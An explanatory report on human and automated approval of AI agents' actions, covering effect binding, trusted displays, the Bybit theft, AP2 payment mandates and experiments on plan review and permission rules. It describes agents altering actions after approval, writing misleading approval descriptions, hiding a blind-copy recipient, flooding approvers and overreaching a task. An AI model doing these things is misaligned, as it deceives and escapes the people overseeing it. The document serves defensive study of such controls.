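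On 20 February 1971, an operator at the National Emergency Warning Center in Colorado loaded the wrong tape and sent radio and television stations the message for a real national emergency instead of a routine test. The message included the correct code word, "hatefulness", and stations that checked it against their sealed list found that it matched. Some interrupted their programmes, but many others carried on, partly because the message arrived at the usual time for a test. The centre's first cancellations were genuine but would have failed the same check because they lacked the proper code word, and it took about 40 minutes to send one that had it.

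According to press reports, the emergency tapes had been hanging next to the test tape, and the centre moved them away from the machine. This makes it harder to pick up the wrong tape but does not help anyone notice that the wrong tape is already running.

The Hawaii alert of 13 January 2018 began with a drill. A supervisor at the state's emergency management agency played the staff a recording that included the word "exercise" but also the phrase "this is not a drill". One warning officer believed that a missile was coming. He selected the live alert and confirmed his choice at the software's prompt. Phones across the state showed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones because it had not prepared a message for a false alarm.

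The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US broadcasting and telephone networks, investigated. The officer was present, had valid credentials and had the authority to send an alert in a real attack, so better authentication would not have prevented the alert. The "are you sure" prompt didn't stop him either, because he meant to send it. The commission criticised the agency for letting one person send an alert to the whole state without anyone else's confirmation. The agency then began requiring two authorised officers to sign in and validate every alert and test, and it prepared a standard correction message.

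A second officer would probably have stopped the Hawaii alert, since others in the room heard the same recording and realised that it was an exercise. Anderson describes a case in which five successive checks failed. In 2007 a US Air Force crew flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake, and nobody noticed they were missing for 36 hours. If each check had failed independently one time in ten, all five would have failed together only once in 100,000 times. But people relied on one another. The storage staff used an out-of-date schedule, the ground crew did not look through the glass portholes in the missiles, and the navigator did not inspect the wing that carried the live ones. Anderson reports that the airmen had replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist.

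Requiring an extra person's agreement helped on a Soviet submarine during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. The captain believed that war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. All three senior officers had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Unlike the American launch officers, he had to judge whether firing was right. A second manager adds little to the invoice check by looking at the same screen, but much more by phoning the supplier.

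## How can a system make sure that the approved action is the one that runs?

The manager's passkey signature covers the 940-dollar payment only if the developer includes the payment details in the challenge. Otherwise, an agent could get a signature for one payment and use it to release another. European law deals with a similar problem in online payments, where a thief might use a customer's approval code for a different transfer.

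### Dynamic linking

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets a requirement called dynamic linking. A payment company that has to authenticate an online payment must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and generate a code specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code. The company may accept each code only once, and it must protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering.

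Suppose the manager approves a payment of 940 dollars to the account ending 4471, and the agent then changes the account to one ending 9032. The bank compares the code with the new payment, finds that they don't match, and refuses the payment even if nobody has noticed the change.

The rules do not require a particular technology. The European Commission (2018) mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible methods, and the European Banking Authority has confirmed that the payer's own device does not have to compute the code.

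The protection depends on what identifies the payee. If the bank uses only the supplier's name, the payment to 9032 still matches the code, because the name hasn't changed. A question submitted to the European Banking Authority uses "payee" to mean an IBAN, the international form of an account number. Under that reading, the payment would no longer match the code.

For a batch of payments, the code has to be specific to the total amount and the payees. If a batch pays 940 dollars to one supplier and 500 to another, swapping the amounts changes neither the total nor the payees, so under a literal reading the same code would still be valid. Tying the code to every line of the batch would be safer.

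### From two fields to the whole action

An agent's tool call may have many arguments that matter besides an amount and a payee, such as an email's recipients, text and attachments. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) extends dynamic linking to all of them. It proposes that an approval protects an action only if somebody who controls the agent cannot produce the approval, and the approval commits to exactly the action that runs. Passkeys and separate devices help with the first condition. The second, called effect binding, means that any change to the action makes the approval invalid.

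The researchers work for a company called Sports Vision AI, and they built a gate of their own to test the idea. For the invoice, it would work like this:

1. The agent proposes the payment, and the gate rewrites the call in a standard form and stores it.
2. The gate computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the stored call.
3. The manager's phone shows the payment on a trusted display, an approval screen that software beyond the agent's reach builds from the stored call.
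4. The manager's passkey signs a challenge that includes the digest.
5. The gate checks the signature, marks the approval as used and runs the stored call.

Without the standard form, which *Faramesh* also uses, "940" and "940.00" would produce different digests for the same amount. The gate also replaces a shortcut to a file with the file's real location, so that the agent cannot redirect the action later by changing the shortcut. A mistake in this step can block approved actions. In one otherwise strong design, a checker written in another programming language would have computed different digests for three of five sample decimal numbers. Leaving a field out of the standard form is more dangerous, because the agent can then change that field without affecting the digest.

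A toy digest shows what happens when one field changes. Let the invoice number be 2207 and use this formula:

digest = remainder when (7 × amount + 31 × account + 101 × invoice number) is divided by 10,007

| Payment | Digest |
|---|---|
| 940 dollars to the account ending 4471 | 7836 |
| 940 dollars to the account ending 9032 | 9129 |
| 5,044 dollars to the account ending 9032 | 7836 |

The manager signs the digest 7836. If the agent changes only the account, the digest becomes 9129 and the gate refuses the payment. But a thief could calculate that a payment of 5,044 dollars to the new account also gives 7836, so the manager's signature would be valid for that payment. Real systems use a digest such as SHA-256, which has about 10^77 possible values, and nobody has found two inputs that produce the same one.

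Running the stored call instead of the agent's second version gives further protection, because the gate would send 940 dollars to 4471 even with the toy digest. If the supplier really has changed banks, the agent has to make a new request.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar rule to text that an attacker may have written. Its gate checks that the choice of tool, the protected arguments and the resulting effects all have authority for the same standardised action. An email about new bank details might legitimately prompt the agent to propose a payment, but the email would not be an authorised source for the account details.

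Many current agent runtimes lack effect binding. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test it in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one passed in part, and four allowed the action to change after approval. OpenAI's toolkit passed because it refused to resume a run whose arguments no longer matched the approved call. Where the default pause lacks this check, a developer can add it.

### Genuine signatures on the wrong transaction

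Effect binding does not help if the screen misdescribes the action. A passkey device signs the challenge without displaying it, so the manager must rely on the page requesting the signature. If the page shows account 4471 but the digest covers a payment to account 9032, the signature is still valid and the digest still matches, so the gate sends the money to the wrong account. The company is also left with strong but misleading evidence that the manager approved the fraudulent payment.

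Something like this happened to Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, when thieves took roughly 1.5 billion dollars from it around 21 February 2025. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

Bybit kept the money in a wallet that needed several people's approval, at least three according to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. The attackers obtained genuine approvals by changing what the signers saw. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they compromised the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, which supplied the wallet, and altered the web page that Bybit's staff used for signing. The page showed a routine transfer from offline storage to an online wallet, but the transaction the staff signed replaced the software that controlled the offline wallet and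 gave the attackers control of it.

The signatures were genuine, and the transaction the staff signed was the one that ran. Extra signers gave little protection because they all relied on the same altered page, much as the American warning displays in 1979 all drew on the same false data.

The signers also had hardware devices, but accounts differ on how much these could have helped. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a company that investigated the theft, told Communications of the ACM that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) puts part of the blame on "blind signing", in which people approve a transaction that the device cannot show in a form they understand. Both could be true, because a separate screen may be safe from the attacker and still be of little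 use if the signer can't interpret the data it shows.

The attackers in this theft compromised a supplier instead of the exchange itself, according to the MSMT, a group of governments that monitors sanctions against North Korea. A company that buys its approval screen has to trust the supplier's updates and the security of its developers.

### What the screen should show

The principle behind a trusted display is "what you see is what you sign". With AI agents, the main threat to this principle is that the agent often writes its own approval request. A hostile web page or email can then influence the description that the person approves, so it may not match the action that runs.

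*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that use a web browser. Its software reads where a form will send its data and what values it contains, and ignores the button's label, which the page's owner can choose freely. It shows the destination and values on a card in the browser's own frame, where the web page can't change them, and checks the action again just before it runs. In 24 test scenarios with five models, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without the card, depending on the model, and never with it. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. A program played the user, so the results show that the card contained the necessary information, but a real user could still overlook it.

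Kodathala and colleagues set similar rules for their own display. It lists every recipient in the title, shows the type of each value, and marks invisible characters that could hide part of a command. The agent's explanation goes into a separate box with a warning. For the changed bank account, the screen might look like this:

```
PAY 940.00 USD to account ending 9032
Warning: first payment to this account
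Invoice: 2207
Agent's explanation (may be false):
    "Paying this week's approved invoice."
```

The agent's explanation is true, but only the account number and the warning give the manager a reason to hesitate.

Different actions also have to look different on the approval screen. In one payment protocol, the signature covered the payee's identifier, but the sample screen showed only a name chosen by the merchant, so two payees could look identical. In another case, payments of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced the same approval request, and both ran once the user accepted.

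### Seven properties and three assumptions

Kodathala and colleagues divide their two-part criterion into seven properties. The last column gives an example of what could go wrong with the invoice if one were missing:

| Property | What it requires | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from the agent | The agent cannot read, forge or answer the approval | The agent approves its own payment |
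| Effect binding | The signature covers the exact action that runs | An approval for 4471 releases a payment to 9032 |
| Freshness and single use | The approval expires and works only once | The company pays the invoice twice |
| Trusted display | Trusted software builds the screen from the action | The screen shows 4471 and the money goes to 9032 |
| Verifiable record | An outsider can check the signature | The company cannot prove to its bank what the manager signed |
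| Limited scope | A standing permission covers only what the person agreed to | "Allow similar payments" also covers a new account |
| Resistance to floods | The agent cannot win approval by asking repeatedly | The manager approves a bad payment among 20 requests |

The researchers used Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols, to prove that their design has several of these properties. In the model, the attacker controls the agent, chooses every tool call and sees every reply. Tamarin confirmed that whenever an action runs, the person approved that action beforehand, and that each approval runs at most one action. Most of the guarantees depend on one or more of three assumptions:

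- The person decides from the trusted part of the screen and ignores the agent's explanation.
- Only the person's own device can register that person's first passkey.
- The page that asks for a signature shows the same action that the device signs.

Tamarin found an attack when any one of the assumptions was removed. Without the first assumption, for example, the agent can write "send 5 to alice" in its explanation while the action pays 500 to an attacker, and the person approves the action based on the explanation.

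The altered page at Bybit violated the last assumption, so a proof of this kind would not have applied to that theft. The proof replaces the need to trust the agent, which may be hostile, with the need to trust a smaller piece of software that somebody has to keep secure. That is still an improvement, because a company can inspect and isolate an approval page much more easily than it can predict what a language model will do.

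The team also tested versions of the gate that lacked certain properties. Four kinds of attack that act after approval always succeeded without effect binding and always failed with it. Attacks with a false description succeeded in 54% of cases without a trusted display and in 3% with it. The attacks that still succeeded used actions that the rules allowed without human approval.

Showing only the payee and the amount gave some protection, but 20% of attacks still got through, compared with 6% for the full display. Many of the attacks that got past the partial display involved emails, where the harm may be in the text or an extra recipient. The payee and amount fields in the European rules suit payments but are too few for agents in general.

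All of these trials used simulated human approvers, and the researchers set how often each one would miss a warning sign. Effect binding works regardless of those settings because the gate makes the comparison, but the figures for the trusted display depend heavily on them. Against a simulated approver that believed whatever the agent wrote, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with or without the display. Removing the agent's explanation from the screen cut this to 5%.

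### Fifteen language models as approvers

Some products already use an automated reviewer instead of a person, so the researchers also tested 15 current models from nine companies in that role. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 near misses, which were harmless requests that looked somewhat suspicious. It saw each request twice, once as the agent described it and once on the trusted display.

| | Agent's description | Trusted display |
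|---|---|---|
| Attacks refused | 30% | 98% |
| Harmless near misses refused | 0% | 16% |

In one attack, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a blind copy to an outsider. All 15 models approved the email when shown the agent's description, which left out the blind copy, but refused it when shown the trusted display, which listed both recipients.

The result reflects the information on the screen more than the models' judgment. No reviewer can object to a blind copy that the description leaves out. When the agent's description did repeat a suspicious detail, such as a web address with a lookalike letter, the models caught it 96% of the time even without the trusted display.

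With the trusted display, the models did worst when the agent had replaced a value with a plausible alternative, catching 88% of those cases. The fraudulent bank account is an example. Even if the display accurately shows 9032, the reviewer also needs to know that the supplier's account used to be 4471.

The 16% false refusal rate is probably an overestimate. The test requests had placeholders where the real messages and reports would go, and many models reasonably refused to send a placeholder to somebody's boss. Models gave this reason for 88 of the 103 false refusals. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%. The models would still have caught 92% of attacks if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss, so the placeholders explain little of their success against attacks. Even the lower false refusal rate is a rough estimate, because the test included only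 11 harmless requests.

Kodathala and colleagues also found that approval on a separate phone gave no measurable benefit over a trusted display on the agent's own computer. The two had the same results in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed because only the phone version offered to allow similar actions in future. This suggests that a company should get the display and the binding right before it buys extra hardware. But the simulated attackers never took control of the computer's display, which is the main threat that a second device guards against, so the result doesn't show that a phone would be useless in an attack like the one on Bybit.

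Flooding the approver with requests still often worked. The gate allowed one open request at a time per session and six calls a minute, and it locked the agent out after three refusals. With these limits, the attacker got a harmful action approved in 45% to 60% of runs, compared with every run without them. The lockout doesn't help more because it still gives the attacker three attempts. If an approver misses one bad request in five, the chance of missing at least one of three is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

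The study had no human participants, so it provides no evidence of how often a manager would read the account number. Measuring this would require experiments with human approvers.

### Checking again at the last moment

The second check that *Faramesh* makes after an approval is needed even when the digest matches, because circumstances can change while the manager is deciding. If a colleague pays invoice 2207 by cheque in that time, the agent's payment still has the digest 7836, but running it would pay the supplier twice. The company's balance or the manager's authority could also change.

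Files can also change while an action awaits approval, so the digest for a command such as `make` has to include a fingerprint of the Makefile's contents. The UT Austin lecture's example of an agent publishing a quiz includes a fingerprint of the questions and a list of conditions, such as no student having attempted the quiz yet. The system rechecks all of these immediately before it publishes the quiz.

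A check made immediately before an action can still be too early. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested 16 kinds of operation on a real database while another program changed the same records. When they forced that change to happen between the check and the action, 45.5% of the actions were unsafe, the same as with no check. Such timing would be much rarer in practice, but the database can close the gap by checking the conditions and performing the action in one indivisible step, which took a median of 0.19 milliseconds.

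It is harder to decide what to check. A version check blocks the action if anything in the record has changed since the agent read it. A condition check looks only at the facts that matter. For the invoice, they might compare like this:

| What happens while the manager decides | Version check on the invoice | Condition: "the invoice is unpaid" |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague adds a note to the invoice | Blocks | Allows |
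| A colleague marks the invoice as paid | Blocks | Blocks |
| The fraud team puts the supplier on hold in another file | Allows | Allows |

In the experiment, the version check blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe after a harmless change, while the condition check blocked none. But the condition check missed all five hazards that the researchers had left out of the stated conditions. A company that can list its conditions with confidence should use a condition check. For rare, high-value payments, where an unnecessary delay would do little harm, a version check may be the better choice because it also catches changes to the record that nobody thought to list.

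The runtime also has to keep its own record of the version. When Zheng and colleagues relied instead on the version number that the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe change, because some models wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new version. When they used the runtime's record, no decisions ended in an unsafe change.

An approval can also go out of date. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) analyses cases in which the record passes its check after somebody has replaced or withdrawn the approval. The system also has to find a single approval that meets every condition, because separate checks can pass on different approvals. Suppose the manager approved the original invoice, then approved a corrected version and withdrew that second approval. A careless system might check whether any approval is still in force and find the first one, then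 check whether anyone approved the current version and find the second. Both checks would pass, even though no approval in force covers the current invoice.

Payments add a complication because the company's records and the bank's are in different systems, so no single database step can cover both. *CONTINUITY* (2026) places the final check in the system that carries out the action, which rechecks the current state and uses up the one-time number before it acts. Its prototype kept everything in one computer's memory, where this is easy. Between a company and a bank, the best option may be to lock the invoice, check the conditions, send the transfer and unlock the invoice when the bank confirms.

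### Approved steps with a forbidden result

A drawback of binding each approval to one exact action is that the approver sees the actions one at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes how an action that is acceptable alone can complete a sequence that the user has forbidden. A log would contain all the steps, but a reviewer would have to piece them together. The paper proposes a ledger that tracks where the data in the pending action came from and shows the approver what the action would complete. The paper's monitor sharply reduced the number of unsafe effects when it was used as a gate.

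The invoice fraud can work this way if a clerk approves the update to the supplier's record as routine housekeeping. The manager's screen then correctly shows that the account for the 940-dollar payment matches the record. Both actions run exactly as approved, but the money goes to an account that nobody phoned the supplier to check.

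## Does approving a plan or a rule in advance protect people?

A person who approves actions one at a time can miss their combined effect, as the clerk and the manager do in the invoice fraud. Approving a plan or writing a standing rule lets a person decide on many actions at once, usually with more time to think, but before anyone knows the details. In two recent experiments, people trusted flawed plans about as readily as good ones, and most of the rules they wrote only postponed the decision. Signed limits on an agent's purchases look more promising, though they still leave some choices to the agent.

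### Trust in plausible plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied what happens when people take part in an agent's planning, in the execution of its plan, or in both. The researchers recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of 248; most of those excluded had failed attention checks. Each participant worked with an agent on six everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The researchers chose the tasks so that three of the agent's plans were correct and three had flaws. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older and weaker model than current agents use, and its actions ran in a simulation.

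Participants who took part in planning could rewrite, add, delete or split steps. Those who took part in execution saw each action before it ran and could accept it, comment on it or replace it. The table gives the share of attempts that ended with a correct result:

| What the participant could change | All six tasks | Currency | Alarms | Trip to Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
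| The actions | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| The plan | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| Both | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

The overall differences are small and could be due to chance, but the individual tasks are more informative. In the currency task, the user wanted two exchanges. The plan put both into one step, but the software ran only one action per step, so the second exchange never happened. Checking the actions didn't help, because the second exchange never came up for approval. A tutorial had explained the one-action rule, but few of the people who could edit the plan ended with a correct result.

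The plan for the trip to Japan, by contrast, was correct, but while carrying it out, the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Approving the plan could not have caught this, just as the manager's approval on Monday could not cover an account number that arrived on Wednesday. Checking the actions raised the success rate from 6% or less to more than 20%, but most people still missed the mistake.

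Letting people edit a plan can also make it worse. The agent's plan for the alarms was already correct, yet success fell from 95% to 75% when people could change the plan but not the actions. Editing lowered the average quality of all three correct plans. Taking part in planning also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating.

The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. In the two groups that could not edit the plans, people trusted flawed plans about as often as correct ones, an average of 87% in both cases.

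That comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because trusting the credit card plan was not foolish. The plan was flawed, but the agent still got the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened. The currency plan is a clearer test, because it could not succeed unless somebody changed it. At least 80% of the people who couldn't change it trusted it.

Participants also had little at stake, since they only had to say whether they trusted a plan and earned a five-pence bonus for each good plan and each correct result. A manager approving real payments might check more carefully. The success rates are also out of date, because newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. But their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, so there is no obvious reason to think people have become better at telling a good plan from one that only looks good.

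### Why users reject more plans than commands

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. That may well be true, because a plan arrives before the work starts and is written for a person to read, whereas a permission request interrupts the work and covers only a single command.

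However, people may reject a plan that is not dangerous. A programmer might turn down a safe plan because it uses an unfamiliar library, leaves out the tests or solves the wrong problem. The finance manager might reject "pay approved invoices this week" because the company prefers to pay at the end of the month. That would count as a rejection, but it would not show that the manager could spot a fraudulent account.

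A plan also contains more to object to. If a plan involves, for illustration, 16 separate choices, and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. The size of a plan could therefore account for the whole gap, even if users paid no more attention to each choice in a plan than to each command.

The low rejection rate for commands is equally hard to interpret, since most commands are probably harmless and deserve approval. To find out whether reviewing plans protects people, researchers would have to mix dangerous plans with ordinary ones and count how many users reject them. Anthropic ran a similar test for single commands, with 1,053 paid testers, but has not reported one for plans.

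### Rules that mostly say "ask"

A standing rule can take effect without anyone reading a plan. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether ordinary people could use such rules to control an agent. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day as it sorted out their email, got them to the airport and finished their travel arrangements.

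The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were part of the task, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. In the other seven, the agent overreached by trying to phone the airport, add travel insurance, delete an old work timesheet, read bank transactions, announce the trip publicly, buy a lounge pass and read private messages.

One group of participants approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions that an automated reviewer passed to them. The third group began by writing four standing rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could let the agent act automatically, require it to ask first, or forbid that kind of action.

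| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Requests for overreach that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for differences between the actions, Yan found that the share of overreach blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower in the rules group than in the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with automated review was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of requests without clearly saving time.

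The automated reviewer in this experiment passed all seven overreach actions to a person, so the comparison doesn't account for overreach that a reviewer misses. In Anthropic's tests of auto mode, the automated reviewer missed 17% of real cases of overreach.

The rules did little because most of them settled nothing. Of the 140 rules, 114 said "ask", 16 said "never" and ten said "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four kinds of action. Together, the 35 participants faced 245 attempts at overreach:

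| Rule that applied | Attempts | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133, after the person approved | 66, after the person refused |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, 133 ran because a person approved them when asked. An "ask" rule, the middle option between "allow" and "never", gives no more protection than the person's later answer.

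"Ask" was still a reasonable choice for some kinds of action. Someone who chose "never" for everything would have blocked all seven overreach actions, but also six of the 11 actions in the task, including the ride to the airport. But no action in the task needed private information. Ten of the 35 people chose "never" for it and 23 chose "ask". If all 35 had chosen "never", the group would have blocked 54% of overreach instead of 39.6%, without blocking any action in the task. They could not have known this when they wrote the rules.

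### Why the rules group said yes more often

Puzzlingly, people with rules approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that approved every action. The rules group had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions. Its rate for reading private messages was 74%, compared with 35%.

People with a "never" rule got no requests, so the strictest people were not counted. This explains only part of the gap. The "never" rules removed 31 of 245 decisions. If the group asked to approve each action had lost the same share of its decisions, all of them refusals, its approval rate would have risen only from 40% to 46%.

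The automated-review group had about as few requests to answer and approved less, so having fewer requests doesn't explain it either. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk, or assumed that a request that followed their own rule was acceptable. These are guesses, because participants were not asked for their reasons.

People didn't always stick to their first opinion. Before the simulated day, Yan asked everyone about similar situations. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group said the agent should "never" do such a thing but then wrote an "ask" rule that covered it. When the request came, they approved the action in 24 of those cases.

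### How much the experiment can show

Yan counted an action as overreach if the task did not call for it, whether or not it was harmful. Most people in every group let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, and many travellers would be glad of the call. People are also entitled to change their minds and approve something extra. It is harder to explain why so many let the agent read private messages or permanently delete a work record, but the messages and records were imaginary, so a careless answer did no harm.

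Participants spent about 11 minutes on the whole study, which is too short to show how people revise their rules over weeks or how approval fatigue builds up. The group with the most requests blocked the most overreach, but it handled only 18, and Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 or more.

Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for only the rules group. In the original random sample, the rules group had only 16 members, but the gap between it and the group that approved every action was slightly wider, at 25 points. The designs being compared also differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show that writing rules by itself made people less careful.

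Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, and their ratings did not differ reliably between groups. A company could not have used such ratings to tell how much overreach its users let through.

In real products, a rule about "spending money" works only if the software can identify which tools spend money. Yan built a classifier that uses a language model to label tools from their names, descriptions and inputs, and simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. With these labels, the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and stopped 4% that they should not have. Asking the user about uncertain cases cut misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The experiment with people used fixed labels, so these errors did not affect its results.

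Yan suggests basing narrow rules on a user's repeated decisions. If a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the software could offer to allow messages to that person while still asking about anyone new. In the invoice example, the company could allow payments to accounts it has paid before, such as the one ending 4471, and require approval for new ones, such as the one ending 9032. Yan did not test such rules, and this one would depend on a record of past payments that the agent cannot change.

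### Rules that allow almost everything

Programmers using Claude Code tend to make the opposite mistake and write rules that allow too much. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 5% of them allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules allowing programs such as Python or Node.

These two figures appear to be shares of all active command-line users. If so, they add up to 48%, compared with the 49.5% who had written any allow rule for shell commands, so nearly all of those users had written one that lets the agent do almost anything. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

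Someone who has approved a dozen harmless Python commands may want the requests to stop, and the obvious rule is to allow Python. That rule covers the commands the user has seen, but also every Python program the agent might write later. Yan's participants wrote their rules before they had seen any requests, so repeated requests had not annoyed them.

The broad rules that auto mode suspends stay in the settings file, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A user who leaves auto mode to supervise the agent more closely could therefore have less protection for Python commands than before.

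### Buying shoes while the user is away

Rules for payments can be more precise, because software can compare a purchase's price, seller and items with what the user agreed to. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open standard for purchases by agents. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys.

The protocol is built on signed permissions called mandates. An open mandate sets the limits within which an agent may buy something, and a closed mandate authorises one finished purchase. Each has two parts. The checkout mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the merchant, while the payment mandate covers how the agent pays and goes to the payment companies. Older descriptions, such as one by the payment company Worldline, use "intent mandate" and "cart mandate" for roughly the open mandate and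 the finished purchase.

If the user is present, they see the finished purchase and approve it directly, much as a bank customer does under dynamic linking. If the user is away, they sign only the open mandates, and the agent signs the closed ones. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, points out that payment systems have so far been built on the assumption that someone is at the checkout.

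The sample files in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* are for a pair of limited-edition gold trainers in a women's size 9. Together with the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*, they show how such a purchase would go:

1. The user asks the agent to buy the shoes. The agent drafts open mandates for one pair, from one named merchant, for at most 200 dollars, valid for one hour.
2. A trusted display shows these limits. The user confirms with a fingerprint or something similar, and the display's software signs the mandates. The mandates name the agent's own key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without that key.
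3. The user leaves. The agent puts the shoes in a basket, and the merchant signs a statement of the final order, at 199 dollars.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates, which contain a digest of the merchant's statement and of the open mandates.
5. The company that supplies the card details checks the payment mandates and issues a token for this payment.
6. The merchant checks the checkout mandates and sends the token to its payment processor, which makes its own checks and takes the money.
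7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, ordinary code has to perform the checks, even at a company that uses a language model for other parts of the sale. The trusted display cannot use a language model at all. Different companies enforce different limits:

| Limit that the user signed | Who checks it | This purchase |
|---|---|---|
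| One pair of the gold shoes in size 9 | The merchant | One matching pair |
| Only from the named merchant | The merchant and the card company | The same merchant |
| At most 200 dollars | The card company | 199 dollars |
| Valid for one hour | Both | The agent signs within 20 seconds |

If the price had risen to 210 dollars, the card company would have refused to issue a token. If the agent had put the wrong size in the basket, the merchant should have refused the order. A dishonest merchant could skip that check to make the sale, but the card company's limits on price and payee would still apply. If the user disputed the purchase, someone could use the signed records to repeat the merchant's check.

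The merchant can verify the signature on the open mandate, but the signature does not always come from the user. The protocol also allows the company that provides the agent to sign on the user's behalf with its own key, and the sample files use such a key. The merchant then relies on the company's assurance that the user agreed. The same company may also run the trusted display. That might be fine if the company keeps the display well separated from the agent, but the merchant can't tell from the signature whether it does.

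### What the limits leave to the agent

The shoe mandate leaves the agent very little choice. It can decide when to buy during the hour, and whether to pay 199 dollars when the limit is 200. Other purchases leave it more choice. If the user accepts red or blue shoes from either of two merchants, the agent chooses the colour and the merchant. An agent misled by text on a web page might pick the more expensive merchant, but it could not spend more than the limit.

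AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies mainly on limits approved in advance to try to cap the damage. The possible loss therefore depends on how tight those limits are. A mandate that allows 12 monthly payments of up to 200 dollars puts 2,400 dollars at risk over the year. Adding a total budget of 1,000 dollars would stop a sixth payment of 200 dollars, provided that whoever checks the budget keeps a correct running total.

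The protocol is weakest at preventing duplicate purchases. Two separate orders, each for one pair of shoes, would both satisfy the limits. The rules forbid the agent from using an open mandate for a second order unless it has a receipt showing that the first was refused. But the protocol assumes that the agent may be hostile, so a rule that depends on the agent's compliance offers little protection. Payment companies may reject overlapping orders, but the protocol does not require them to. A user who signs for one pair at up to 200 dollars would be safer with a payment company that accepts each mandate for only one purchase.

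Software must also be able to check the limits. In one of the protocol's examples, a user asks for two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than 1,000 dollars. The protocol has standard limits for price and number of tickets, but not for closeness to the stage. Unless the user lists acceptable seats, the agent decides what counts as close. A merchant that is unsure can refuse to complete the order until the user returns and approves the actual seats, although by then the tickets may have sold out.

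The standard limits have no field for the bank account on the supplier's invoice. They identify a payee only by an ID, a name and sometimes a website. The protocol began with card payments, and support for bank transfers is still planned. It does allow new kinds of limits, so a company could define one for the account number. If the manager had signed a mandate on Monday for payments to 4471 only, the bank could have refused Wednesday's payment to 9032 without asking anyone.

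## Do people notice a dangerous action when asked to approve it?

If no signed limit blocks the payment to the account ending 9032, the runtime may send it to the manager for approval. Even if the screen is accurate and the answer is genuine, the manager still has to notice that something is wrong. Recent experiments suggest that people approve many requests they should refuse, although they approve fewer of them when the information is clearer.

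### One dangerous command in a session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

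| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

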